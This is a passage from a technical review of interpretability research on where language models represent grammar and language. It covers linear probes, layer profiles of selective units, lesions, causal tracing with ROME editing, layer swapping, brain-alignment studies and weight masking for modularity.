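A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each coordinate of a model's activity by a learned weight and adds up the results, so its weights define one direction in that activity. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on six models with one to nine billion parameters to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.

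The probe was trained on 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books, along with copies corrupted by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring words. Its input was the residual stream at the last token. Although its training data did not include BLiMP, for Llama-3.1-8B it picked the acceptable sentence in about 84% of BLiMP's pairs, compared with 78% for the model's own probabilities, averaged per token. The probe did worse than probability at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones when both were grammatical, so it responded to more than how likely a sentence was.

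Wang and colleagues' probes also worked in languages they were not trained on. With Gemma-2-9B, an English probe picked the acceptable sentence in 75% of Chinese pairs, compared with 62% for the model's probabilities, though probability was slightly better on Dutch pairs. An English direction that works in Chinese supports the idea that languages can share directions even when their top coordinates differ.

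To see how few coordinates a probe needs, Wang and colleagues trained one on all the layers at once with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which forces most weights to zero. They kept between 0.01% and 0.5% of the coordinates and trained a new probe on those alone. For comparison, they trained probes on 30 random sets of coordinates of the same size.

Probes worked well even on the smallest sets, which had about ten coordinates. Random sets also did better than chance, but the advantage of the chosen coordinates over them grew as the sets became smaller. Information about grammaticality is therefore spread across many coordinates but more concentrated in some of them.

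A simple calculation shows how both can be true. A hypothetical model has 131,072 coordinates. The averages for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences differ by 0.8 standard deviations in 13 of them and by 0.2 in the rest. If the noise is independent across coordinates, the best probe separates the two kinds of sentence by the square root of the sum of the squared differences, and its accuracy follows from the normal distribution.

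| Coordinates | Share | Accuracy, strongest coordinates | Accuracy, ordinary coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.01% | 92.5% | 64.1% |
| 66 | 0.05% | 94.7% | 79.2% |
| 131 | 0.1% | 96.4% | 87.4% |
| 655 | 0.5% | 99.8% | 99.5% |

The 13 strong coordinates give a large advantage when the probe can use only 13, but with 655 the weak coordinates together make up for it. Real coordinates share much of their noise, so adding more of them helps less than in this example. The advantage should still shrink as coordinates are added, as it did when AlKhamissi and colleagues predicted brain activity from larger sets.

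A signal can also be concentrated in the sense that it occupies a single direction. Yao and colleagues found that the main attention head for agreement in Pythia-1b passes on whether the subject is singular or plural through a one-dimensional channel. That single direction could still affect every coordinate of the residual stream.

Wang and colleagues showed that a classifier can read grammaticality from about ten coordinates of the stream. They did not ablate these coordinates, so their result does not establish whether the model uses or needs them. The model's next layer may read grammaticality from quite different coordinates.

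### Which findings survive a change of basis

The choice of axes casts the least doubt on findings about MLP neurons, because a rotated set of neurons would not compute the same thing. These findings include the 18 agreement neurons in Pythia-1b and Han and colleagues' separation of language from reasoning. Findings about whole attention heads and MLP blocks don't depend on the axes either, because removing a component's entire contribution to the residual stream has the same effect whichever axes one uses. This covers Hanna and colleagues' main circuits, but their finer circuits do depend on the axes, because they are built from single coordinates of each component's output.

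AlKhamissi and colleagues damaged models by zeroing 1% of their coordinates, which removes a small part of the space in which a model's activity varies. In a rotated copy of the model, removing the same part would do the same harm, although that part would no longer line up with any set of units. The result therefore shows that the models depend heavily on a small part of the residual stream, but not that this part is naturally made of units or that a localiser using other axes would have found it.

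Overlap between sets of residual coordinates depends much more on the choice of coordinates. In the toy network with number and tense, the two properties share no units in the original coordinates and both units in the rotated ones, so the overlap goes from 0% to 100% even though their directions stay at right angles. Rotation could similarly raise or lower the overlaps that Kryvosheieva and colleagues found between grammatical rules. Measuring the angles between the rules' directions would show whether agreement is still separate from the rest of grammar.

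The same distinction applies to the grammaticality probe. If the stream is rotated, a probe that uses every coordinate can rotate its weights to match, so its success hardly depends on the axes. The figure of 0.01% does depend on them, because the penalty that produced it is smaller for weights that line up with the axes. The penalty is 1 for weights of (1, 0) and 1.41 for the same weights rotated by 45 degrees.

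## How selective units are spread over the layers

Rotating the residual stream changes which coordinates look selective but not the order of the layers, so researchers can still study how deep in the network the selective units lie. They usually report a layer profile, which is the share of selected units at each depth. Its shape depends partly on the model and partly on how researchers count the units.

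### One cutoff or one per layer

AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked all the residual-stream coordinates in a model together, so one layer could supply hundreds of the top 1% and another none. If they had taken the top 1% of each layer instead, every layer of Llama 3 8B would have supplied about 41, and the distribution across layers would have been flat for any model. Cui and colleagues took the same share of weights from every layer in their multilingual lesions, so those lesions can't show where the important weights are concentrated.

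Using a single cutoff for the whole model assumes that t-values are comparable across layers. Suppose a coordinate averages 5.2 on sentences and 5.0 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 0.2. With 240 inputs of each kind, its t is 10.95. If later layers add unrelated variation with a standard deviation of 0.4, the total standard deviation rises to √(0.2² + 0.4²) = 0.447, and t drops to 4.90. The difference between the two averages is still 0.2, but the coordinate may fall out of the top 1%. A decline in selective units across layers can therefore reflect more unrelated variation rather than a smaller difference between sentences and non-words.

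### The share of top units and the selectivity index

AlKhamissi and colleagues report two measures. One is the percentage of units in each layer that belong to the top 1%. The other is a selectivity index, which needs no ranking:

index = sum of (1 − p) over coordinates with corrected p below 0.05 / number of coordinates in the layer

Here p is the probability of a difference at least this large if a coordinate responded equally to sentences and non-words. Thousands of tests would produce many false alarms without correction, so the correction limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the coordinates that pass.

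Every coordinate that passes adds between 0.95 and 1 to the sum, so the index is almost the same as the fraction that pass. If 1,000 of a layer's 4,096 coordinates pass with an average p of 0.01, the index is 990 / 4,096, or 0.242, and the fraction is 0.244. The formula also does not depend on the direction of the difference, so with a two-sided test, coordinates that respond more to non-words would count too, unless the researchers excluded them.

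The two measures can rank layers in opposite orders. Suppose the cutoff for the top 1% is a t of 20. One layer has 100 coordinates that pass the test, all with a t of 30, and another has 3,000, all with a t of 10. The first layer has more coordinates in the top 1%, but the second has more that pass the test.

| | Layer with a few strong coordinates | Layer with many weaker ones |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates in the top 1% | 100 | 0 |
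| Selectivity index | about 0.02 | about 0.73 |

The index also depends on the size of the experiment. Four times as many sentences and non-word strings would roughly double every t-value, so more coordinates would pass the threshold and the index would rise. The ranking would stay much the same. Comparing the index between layers of one model makes sense, but its absolute value means little.

### Clusters, and the effect of instruction tuning

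In the 18 models that AlKhamissi and colleagues mapped, the top language coordinates cluster in some layers. The coordinates from their mathematics localiser also cluster, but those from their theory-of-mind localiser are more spread out. They suggest that this may be because the theory-of-mind localiser uses so few stories. That is plausible, since chance strongly affects t-values in such a small sample, and its effects wouldn't obviously be concentrated in particular layers. The spread probably doesn't come from averaging activations over all tokens, because they did this for both mathematics and theory of mind, and the mathematics coordinates still cluster. For language, they used only the last token.

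Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, hardly changes the language profile. The 18 models include five pairs of untuned and tuned versions, although the tuned Gemma is also a later release. The similarity within pairs suggests that the profile forms during the original training on text. When Roll and colleagues lesioned models, the tuned ones showed 81% fewer symptoms than the untuned ones, but the relative frequencies of the symptoms were also similar, with an average correlation of 0.857. Tuning seems to make the models more resistant to lesions without reorganising them much.

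### Counting one coordinate twenty times

A more basic problem is that a profile of residual-stream coordinates counts the same coordinate again at every depth. Because the stream carries values forward, a coordinate can stay selective from layer 5 through layer 24 and contribute 20 of the roughly 1,311 entries in Llama 3 8B's top 1%. Three invented cases with about 1,300 entries each show how much this matters.

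| Case | Entries in each of layers 1–19 | Entries in each of layers 20–32 | Different coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 makes 41 coordinates selective, and they stay so | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| A different 41 coordinates are selective after each layer | 41 | 41 | 1,312 |
| Layer 20 makes 101 coordinates selective, and they stay so | 0 | 101 | 101 |

The first two cases have identical flat profiles, although only one layer contributes in the first and every layer contributes in the second. In the third, a single layer creates what looks like a language region 13 layers deep.

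Researchers could correct for counting the same coordinate at several layers by reporting the number of different coordinates beside the number of entries. They could also count a coordinate only at the layer where it first becomes selective, or record what each block adds to the stream instead of the running total. Each MLP neuron belongs to one layer, so it is counted only once. However, a signal that stays in the stream can still drive neurons in many later layers, so a profile of neurons also partly reflects how long a signal lasts.

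### Grammatical rules at both ends of the network

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* gives a better kind of layer profile because its search covers only the attention and MLP outputs, which are what each block adds to the residual stream. Kryvosheieva and colleagues counted each coordinate once for each grammatical category.

The coordinates for subject-verb and determiner-noun agreement were concentrated in the final layers. Those for words like "ever", quantifiers, ellipsis (leaving out words that the context supplies) and several rules about questions were concentrated in the initial layers. Some categories, including irregular forms and anaphor agreement, were split between the initial and final layers. The middle layers had few syntactic coordinates.

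The test sentences may explain part of this split. When two sentences differ only in having "clearly" or "ever", an early coordinate could separate them by responding to "clearly" without representing the rule. In an agreement pair, "chairs" is right after "those" and wrong after "that", so the model has to combine the two words to detect an error. That would tend to put the agreement coordinates in deeper layers, but it doesn't explain why they are in the last layers and not the middle ones.

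Kryvosheieva and colleagues note that the gap in the middle layers contradicts a 2019 study of BERT by Jawahar and colleagues. That study was one of several early ones that trained classifiers on a model's activity and found syntactic information in intermediate layers. The two findings can be reconciled, because a classifier reads the whole stream, including what earlier layers have written to it. Syntax can therefore be easy to read in the middle even if the middle blocks add little to it. BERT is also a different kind of model, which uses the words on both sides of each word.

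### Why language neurons appear early

Han and colleagues mapped which layers contain the MLP neurons with the largest estimated effects on each task. They averaged over their six models and expressed depth as a percentage, because the models have different numbers of layers. The neurons for language and for all three kinds of reasoning were concentrated in the same mid-to-late layers, although the neurons there were mostly different for each domain. Only language also had a substantial number of neurons in the early layers. Han and colleagues interpret this as a processing hierarchy, in which early layers parse the text and later systems reason about the result.

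Their choice of token suggests a simpler explanation. They applied attribution patching only at the last token before the answer, so a neuron scores highly only if its activity there differs between the two versions of a problem. The prompts "132 - 129 =" and "130 - 129 =" end in the same token, so at that position the two runs start with the same vector and can differ only after attention brings in information about the changed number. Neurons in the first few layers will therefore tend to score low, even if those layers do a lot at the position of the changed number.

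Judging by the examples that Han and colleagues give, the paired prompts in three of their eight language tasks end in the word that changes. The subject-verb prompts are "The actresses" and "The actress", for example, and the determiner-noun prompts end in "these" or "this". In such tasks, activity at the last token differs between the two prompts from the earliest layers, so early neurons can score highly.

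The early language neurons may therefore come mostly from these three tasks. Han and colleagues could check this by counting early neurons in the other five tasks, such as the one where "Katherine can't help" should continue with "herself". If they still found many, the case for early parsing would be much stronger. Their graph also uses a logarithmic scale, which makes small numbers look larger. On an axis from 1 to 1,000, a layer with 10 neurons reaches a third of the full height.

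### Neurons for particular languages

Tang and colleagues found that in LLaMA-2 70B, neurons that respond to one language more than others are concentrated in the bottom and top layers, in a lopsided U. The model's representations of the same text in different languages followed the opposite trend and were more similar in the middle layers than at either end. The researchers infer that the bottom layers convert each language into a shared representation and the top layers convert it back into the vocabulary of one language.

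*LinguaMap* describes a similar sequence, with reasoning in the middle layers. It also provides causal evidence for the final-layer end of the U. Training only the final layers, which hold 3% to 5% of the parameters, made Qwen-3-32B and Bloom-7.1B respond in the right language over 98% of the time across six languages, without lowering their accuracy.

The evidence for the early-layer end of the U is weaker. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) found very few language-specific neurons in the early layers of Llama-3.1 for any of 21 languages, and clear peaks in the later layers. Neurons for Germanic languages were concentrated around layers 24 to 26. But *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports a U shape in Llama-3.1-8B, both with Tang and colleagues' LAPE score and with a new method.

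The counts reduce the disagreement between the two studies. LAPE selected 43 neurons in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, 2 in the second, 11 in the third and 90 in the fourth. If it selected a full 1% of the model's MLP neurons, an even spread would put about 143 in each layer, so all four layers are below average. Any early concentration would have to begin after the fourth layer. The method also affects which neurons count as selective. Only one of the 43 neurons in the first layer also belongs to the set that the study compares with LAPE's.

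A U-shaped profile can also come mainly from one category. *A Computational Approach to Language Contact* (2026) used LAPE to look for neurons specific to a grammatical case or gender. Both kinds peaked in layers 2 and 12, and the number of case neurons dropped substantially in between. But in nearly every layer, most gender neurons were specific to the neuter, and there were few masculine or feminine neurons in any layer.

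*Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* (2024) plotted the MLP neurons of Llama-2-7B on a grid of 32 layers by 11,008 neurons per layer. Neurons relevant to academic subjects formed visible regions, while those relevant to particular languages were more scattered, especially for Arabic and Russian. The study suggests that a model needs its language neurons at several stages of processing.

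Only the depth of these regions is meaningful, however, because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their weights, would not change the model's behaviour. Adjacent neurons in the grid are therefore no more closely related than neurons at opposite ends of the same layer.

### Symptoms by depth of damage

To study how the effects of damage varied with depth, Roll and colleagues used lesions that removed at least 75% of a matrix's weights, in models with 16 or 26 layers. Three syntactic symptoms, including missing function words and missing word endings, peaked when the damage was in the earliest layers. Several semantic symptoms, such as unclear meaning and invented words, came mostly from damage in the first half of the network. Phonological and fluency symptoms, such as sound errors in words and false starts, peaked when the damage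 was about 60% of the way through the network. Lesions deeper than about 70% of the way through had almost no effect.

Roll and colleagues found this order surprising, because sounds and fluency seem like lower-level matters than meaning. They speculate that late layers handle the mechanics of putting a message into words because they are close to the output. A smaller test on a three-billion-parameter Qwen model gives some support for the early part of the pattern. Damaging one of the MLP matrices in the early layers hurt the model's performance on 70 minimal pairs testing syntax and meaning.

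The graph behind these results rescales each symptom so that its lowest rate becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. A symptom that rises from 0.1% to 0.3% of responses then looks the same as one that rises from 10% to 30%, and the peak of a rare symptom may depend on a handful of responses. Across depth, the average correlation between fluency symptoms was also only 0.295, compared with 0.521 for symptoms in the same category overall and 0.226 for symptoms in different categories, so it isn't clear that fluency is tied to a distinct depth.

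### Which differences the methods explain

| Study | Unit | Measure | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlKhamissi and colleagues | Residual-stream coordinate, last token | Stronger response to sentences than to non-words | Clustered in some layers |
| Kryvosheieva and colleagues | Coordinate of a block's output, last token | Stronger response to grammatical sentences | Early, late or both, depending on the rule |
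| Han and colleagues | MLP neuron, last token before the answer | Estimated effect on the answer | Mid-to-late for every domain, and also early for language |
| Hanna and colleagues | Whole MLP block | Membership of a circuit | Every depth |
| Tang and colleagues | MLP neuron, all tokens | Active in only one or a few languages | Bottom and top |
| *Language Arithmetics* | Language-specific neuron | Number in each layer | Late |
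| Roll and colleagues | Weight matrix | Symptoms after damage | Syntax and meaning early, fluency and sounds later |

The flat profile in the study by Hanna and colleagues is the easiest to explain. They count whole blocks in their MLP backbone, so the result is compatible with any distribution of neurons that leaves no layer empty.

Three things may explain why lesions to the final layers were harmless even though some coordinates that respond to agreement errors are found late in the network. A coordinate can respond strongly to an agreement error without being necessary for the model to get agreement right. Late damage also has fewer layers left in which to grow. Finally, Roll and colleagues looked for symptoms in freely written text, where a model can avoid difficult agreement, which it can't do when it has to choose between the two sentences of a minimal pair.

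The layer profiles for language in general and for individual languages differ mainly because they come from different research questions. LAPE excludes neurons that are equally active in every language, so a U-shaped distribution of language-specific neurons does not show how much of the language processing in the middle layers is shared across languages.

The methods don't yet explain the disagreement over language-specific neurons in early layers, because two of the studies examined Llama-3.1 and still described its profile differently. They also don't explain why Kryvosheieva and colleagues found agreement at the very end of the network. Much of the uncertainty would disappear if someone ran several of these measures on one model, with the same sentences, and recorded MLP neurons at every token. Any remaining differences in depth would have to come from what the measures detect.

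## From where selective units sit to where a capability resides

A cluster in a layer profile suggests an argument about where language is in a model:

1. Language-selective units cluster in certain layers.
2. Those units do the computing behind the model's language competence.
3. So the competence resides in those layers.

The first premise depends on the measure, since studies that count different units find the cluster at different depths. The second is weaker, because a unit can respond strongly to sentences even if later layers don't use its value. The ablations by AlKhamissi and colleagues show that models depend on the residual-stream coordinates the localiser selects. But a coordinate recorded after layer 20 may hold a value that layer 5 wrote, so the damage from zeroing it doesn't show that layer 20 computed anything.

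Even if both premises are true, the conclusion also requires that no other layer is essential to language. Language could depend on highly active units in layers 15 to 20 and just as much on layers 1 to 14.

"Resides" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a layer computes a piece of information, holds it in a form that a classifier can read, or uses it, or that changing the layer alters what the model does. Each meaning often applies to a different layer.

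### The number of "keys", layer by layer

Selective units can sit in different layers from the ones that produce a capability, as a hypothetical six-layer model shows. The model receives "The keys on the cabinet" and must predict the verb at the position of "cabinet". The token "keys" carries its plural number from the start. The attention block in layer 3 copies that number to the position of "cabinet", and the MLP block in layer 5 uses it to make "are" more likely. The other four layers don't contribute to agreement.

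In the table, "swapping" means replacing the running vector at one position, just after the named layer, with the vector from "The key on the cabinet".

| Layer | Subject's number readable at "cabinet" | Swapping at "keys" changes the verb | Swapping at "cabinet" changes the verb | Deleting the layer ruins agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 (copies the number) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
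| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 5 (pushes towards "are") | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | Yes | No | Yes | No |

A localiser that recorded the stream at the last token would find number-selective coordinates in layers 3 to 6, although layers 4 and 6 contribute nothing. Deleting layers identifies layers 3 and 5. Retraining any layer could change the verb. For example, layer 1 could learn to erase the plural at "keys", and layer 6 could learn to add a stronger push towards "is".

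In Gemma 2B, Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that an attention head in layer 13 moves the subject's number to the last position, where a neuron in the same layer responds to it. They used sentences with a relative clause between subject and verb. If the model treats "on the cabinet" the same way, the number reaches the last position in layer 13, and the model starts to use it there. But the head must take the number from "keys" rather than "cabinet", so earlier layers must already have marked "keys" as the subject.

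The grammatical number of "keys" can be read from a much wider range of layers. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained classifiers on the residual stream of 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1, in up to six languages. One task was to recover a word's inflection, such as its number or tense. Linear classifiers were 0.9 to 1.0 accurate in nearly every case, and accuracy hardly changed from the first layer to the last. Accuracy for Turkish was a little lower, at 0.85 to 0.92.

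Li and Subramani read each word's inflection at that word's own position, so the correct answer at "cabinet" would be "singular". A classifier can presumably still detect that "keys" is plural in layers above the head that has already collected this information. Their flat profile therefore doesn't show when the grammatical number of "keys" becomes available for choosing the verb. A probe for that has to specify the position as well as the layer.

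Their other task was to recover a word's lemma, or dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked". The linear classifiers did best in the early layers and worse in later ones, falling from 0.9 to 0.3 in one model. Small neural networks trained on the same activity declined less, so the later layers still held some information about the lemma that a linear classifier couldn't read.

### The dispute over BERT

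In the best-known claim about the order of linguistic processing, Tenney and colleagues reported in 2019 that BERT represents the steps of a traditional language-processing system in the expected sequence: parts of speech, parsing, named entities, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). They described these steps as localisable, but also found that BERT often revises an early decision when later layers resolve an ambiguity, so a step doesn't always finish where it first appears.

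Niu and colleagues re-examined this evidence in 2022 and argued that it did not establish such a separation. They thought depth alone was a poor way to describe how BERT organises language.

Later work supports a weaker version of the order from syntax to semantics. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) calls this order an emerging consensus, but its linear methods only partly confirm it. Wang and colleagues found that their grammaticality probe worked in most layers of current models, and generally best in the middle ones, so information about grammar isn't confined to the early layers.

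*Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for errors. Errors in word form and syntax typically raise surprisal in earlier layers than errors in meaning do, while violations of common sense often cause no significant rise at any intermediate layer. If common sense had its own place in the later layers, we might expect surprisal to rise there.

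*Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) uses no trained classifiers, only the geometry of the representations in BERT, GPT-2, Qwen, Gemma and Llama. In the early layers, the vectors that repel others very often belong to function words such as "the" and "on". This tendency fades with depth and reverses around the middle layers. The study associates the early layers with syntax and finds hints of semantics in the late ones.

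The reversal is interesting because it appears in such different models, but separating function words from content words falls far short of working out a sentence's structure. Function words are also far more frequent, so the early layers may be sorting tokens partly by frequency. Controlling for frequency would show how much of the pattern reflects syntax.

This evidence shows where probes can read information most easily, but the model may not use that information. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) compared syntax probes with performance on targeted grammar tests and concluded that the probes fail to explain that performance. The order found in BERT may well still roughly describe what the layers contain, but it doesn't show which layer does which job.

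### Finding a fact and editing it

Research on factual recall has tested more directly whether knowing where information sits in a network helps to control it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether the layers where a method locates a fact are the best ones to edit. They used GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, and 652 facts that it recalled correctly.

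To locate a fact, they used causal tracing, which has three steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record the probability of "Seattle", which was 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the vectors for the tokens of "The Space Needle" and run the model again. The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the original activity at one token in a few neighbouring layers, and see how much of the probability returns.

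The tracing effect is the share of the loss that step 3 recovers:

effect = (p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_original − p_noisy)

If restoring some MLP outputs brought the probability of "Seattle" back to 0.40, the effect would be 0.399 / 0.922, or about 0.43. Earlier tracing, averaged over many facts, had pointed to early-to-middle MLP layers, and researchers chose those layers for editing. But individual facts varied, and many seemed to be in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

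The main editing method, ROME, changes one matrix in one MLP block so that the model gives a chosen false answer. Hase and colleagues scored each edit by the fraction of the possible increase in the false answer's probability that it achieved. If tracing shows where to edit, an edit at a given layer should work best for facts with a large tracing effect there. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6 and near zero in most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

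These percentages may make tracing look worse than it is. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the high scores are also a problem for inferring control from location, because editing almost any layer can change a fact, including layers where tracing finds little of it.

Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods, including fine-tuning a single layer, and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than about three percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit had to make the model answer correctly despite a noisy subject, which is almost the situation that tracing creates.

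Their explanation is that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. Each layer adds to the stream, so an edit in one layer can override what several others have contributed. They still see value in tracing, which shows where a representation carries the fact during a run and had helped to reveal the importance of the subject's last token, but they treat where to intervene as a separate question. They warn that their results cover short factual prompts in English and may not extend to larger models.

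The grammar experiments discussed so far don't include this comparison. In *LinguaMap*, training only the final layers made two models answer in the right language, which shows that those layers can control the choice of language. The results on facts raise the question of whether training the middle layers would work just as well.

To run a version of this experiment for agreement, an experimenter could use patching to measure how strongly each layer carries the subject's number in each sentence. They would then train one layer at a time to produce "is" after plural subjects and check whether patching predicts where the training works best. The results might differ from those for facts because a change to agreement has to carry over to thousands of nouns, while an edit to the Space Needle's location concerns one association. Training might therefore work in fewer layers.

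### Deleting, swapping and repeating layers

If a capability resided in a few layers, removing or moving those layers should harm it far more than doing the same to others. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) tested such changes on models without retraining them. The first and last layers differed from the middle ones, which were surprisingly uniform. On some kinds of problem, the models still worked when layers were skipped or reordered, and even when middle layers ran in parallel.

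Emergence AI's *Exploring the Functional Roles of Transformer Layers*, which appears to summarise the same experiments, adds that mathematics and reasoning were more sensitive to layer order than semantic tasks. Shuffling the layers did comparatively little harm. Repeating one layer in place of others did the most harm, and performance quickly fell to the baseline. This repetition would have been harmless if the middle layers all did the same thing, so they can't all be doing the same thing.

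Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, shows how much the verdict on a layer depends on the test. (An earlier title was *Layer Equivalence Is Not a Property of Layers Alone*.)

| Test | Change to the model | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Copy one layer's weights over another's | Whether one layer can do the other's job |
| Interchange | Exchange the weights of two layers | Whether their order matters |
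| Deletion | Remove a layer | What the layer adds to the rest |
| Averaging | Blend the weights of two layers | Whether their parameters are compatible |

For replacement and interchange, Garcia compared the next-token probabilities before and after the change using the KL divergence. With p for a token's original probability and q for its new one:

KL = sum of p × ln(p/q) over all tokens

It is zero when nothing changes. In GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, 98 of the 276 possible pairs of layers had a replacement KL below 0.10, and the most similar pairs were nearly all within layers 4 to 8. Pairs that included the first or last layer were above 2.0. (The last layer is less certain, because Garcia also counts 22 of the 23 neighbouring pairs as below 0.10, and those would have to include the last layer and the one before it.)

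Larger models gave less consistent results. In Qwen3-8B, deleting layers chosen by interchange did several times less damage than deleting layers chosen by replacement. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two methods worked equally well. Choosing layers by similar activity worked poorly in Qwen3-8B. Deleting layer 7, which was chosen this way, raised perplexity by 9.6%, while deleting layer 17, which was chosen by interchange, raised it by 2.5%.

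Interchanging two layers disturbed the output no more than replacing one in any of the models tested, and in two Pythia models the gap between the two effects grew during training. This is probably because both layers still run after an interchange, whereas a replacement removes one layer's work. The claim that a capability resides in layer 17 can therefore mean either that the model needs that layer's weights or that it needs them at that depth. A harmless interchange is evidence against the second claim but not the first.

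The results also partly resolve a puzzle raised by Hase and colleagues. They found it surprising that many layers could store the same fact, because swapping layers arbitrarily badly damages a transformer. But swapping neighbouring layers in the middle of some models apparently does little damage.

None of these measures tracks grammatical accuracy directly. Suppose a model gives "are" a probability of 0.51 and "is" 0.49, and a swap reverses the two. The model now gets the agreement wrong, but the KL is only 0.0008. If "are" falls from 0.8 to 0.6 instead, the KL is about 0.09, more than 100 times larger, but the model still gets the agreement right. Perplexity has a similar weakness, because most tokens in ordinary text don't test any given rule.

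In the work covered so far, the closest grammar result comes from damaging one early MLP matrix in a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, which lowered the model's accuracy on 70 minimal pairs. Running BLiMP after deleting each layer in turn, and after swapping each pair of neighbouring layers, would take little compute and be far more informative. A small drop in accuracy would still not prove that a deleted layer is irrelevant, since later layers can compensate for its loss.

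### Predicting brain activity from each layer

Brain recordings might seem to offer independent evidence of where language competence is located in a model. If one group of layers predicted activity in the brain's language areas much better than the others did, that group would look like the model's counterpart to the language network.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, found little sign of this. They used recordings of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French, and fitted regressions to predict activity in 416 brain regions from a model's layers. The well-predicted regions were similar in all three languages and changed very little from layer to layer.

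Earlier studies had reported an order across layers. In one, as Yang and colleagues describe it, intermediate layers of BERT best predicted activity in the primary auditory cortex, and deeper layers best predicted activity in regions such as the angular gyrus and frontal cortex. These differences could be real but small compared with what all the layers share. Yang and colleagues suggest that much of the match between the models and brain activity comes from information about words and their meanings that is preserved from layer to layer. In support of this, word vectors that stay the same in every context often predicted brain activity about as well as the models' contextual vectors.

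Their main models were BERT variants, and they averaged the recordings within each region, which could hide finer differences between layers. Even so, if nearly every layer predicts the same areas about equally well, we can't use a good match to the language network to identify the layers where language competence resides.

### What would license the inference

To make a stronger case for location, researchers could start by ablating selective units and their matched partners one layer at a time, as in the stricter control for the language localiser but with each layer tested separately. Suppose that zeroing 50 selective MLP neurons in layer 13 lowers the BLiMP score by 20 points and zeroing their partners lowers it by 2, while in layer 25 the losses are 5 and 4. The extra loss from zeroing the selective neurons is then 18 points in layer 13 but only 1 in layer 25. Lesioning several neighbouring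 layers together would help reveal redundancy.

Patching by layer and token position would then separate storage of the subject's number from its transfer. In the six-layer example, layer 3 is where swapping the vector at "keys" stops affecting the verb and swapping the vector at "cabinet" starts to. The same kind of shift in a real model would show at which layer the subject's number moves. If several heads in different layers moved it, the shift would be gradual, and the transfer could not be attributed to any single layer.

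Testing the missing premise, that no other layer does essential work, requires a sufficiency test like the one Hanna and colleagues ran on circuits, but applied to a group of whole layers instead of a set of edges. In the six-layer example, layers 3 and 5 together still produce "are", but neither does alone. If layers 10 to 15 of a real model recovered most of the preference for the right verb across many nouns and sentence types, it would be reasonable to locate the choice of verb form in those layers.

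That still falls far short of locating grammar because, as with an agreement circuit, the rest of the model still supplies whatever the two sentences share. We could place formal competence as a whole in layers 10 to 15 only if those layers also passed the test for questions, quantifiers and word meaning. That is unlikely, because Kryvosheieva and colleagues found the coordinates for agreement mostly in the final layers and those for quantifiers and several question rules in the initial ones.

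## Why specialised units arise, and what happens when they are built in

A transformer starts training with random weights and no units specialised for agreement, quantifiers or any other function. If training pushes any large network towards separate units for separate functions, we should expect most models to have language units. But evidence from one kind of network may not apply to another if specialisation depends on the tasks and the architecture. Small networks are a good place to start because researchers choose the functions themselves and know what a modular solution would look like.

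### Finding a module by masking weights

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for modules among a network's weights, the individual numbers in its matrices, rather than among its units. They regard units as little more than wires. An MLP neuron in a large model has thousands of weights, so agreement and arithmetic could both use one neuron and still rely on different weights. Their method has five steps:

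1. Train the network on the whole task, then freeze its weights.
2. Give each weight a score, l, which sets the probability of keeping it at 1 / (1 + e^−l). Every probability starts at 0.9.
3. Run the network on one subtask, such as addition. For each weight, draw a 1 or a 0 with that probability and multiply the weight by it.
4. Adjust the scores to reduce the error on the subtask plus a penalty, α × (sum of all the scores).
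5. Keep the weights whose probability ends above 0.5. They form the module for that subtask.

Lowering a weight's score always reduces the penalty, so training lowers the score of any weight that isn't needed for the subtask until the mask removes it. A weight stays if removing it would increase the error by more than lowering its score would reduce the penalty. The mask contains only ones and zeros because intermediate values could rescale the weights and change what the network computes.

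Choosing which weights to keep is a kind of training, so a mask might produce a solution that the intact network never used. As a good safeguard, Csordás and colleagues also inverted their masks, which removes the module and keeps everything else. If the intact network depended on the module, the network without it should fail that subtask and still manage the other one.

### Learning the same function twice

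In the first experiment, networks added or multiplied two numbers and gave the last two digits of the answer. Both operations used the same input and output units, and an extra input specified which operation to perform. In both a feedforward network and an LSTM, the two operations shared fewer weights in the hidden layers than in the input and output layers, so the networks specialised to some degree.

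The overlap alone may overstate the specialisation, because multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. Even if every addition weight also served multiplication, the Jaccard index would be only 0.26 (1 / 3.8). The errors are more informative. With only its addition weights, the feedforward network tended to add when the input specified multiplication. The LSTM tended to produce invalid outputs, which suggests that it had mixed the two operations more.

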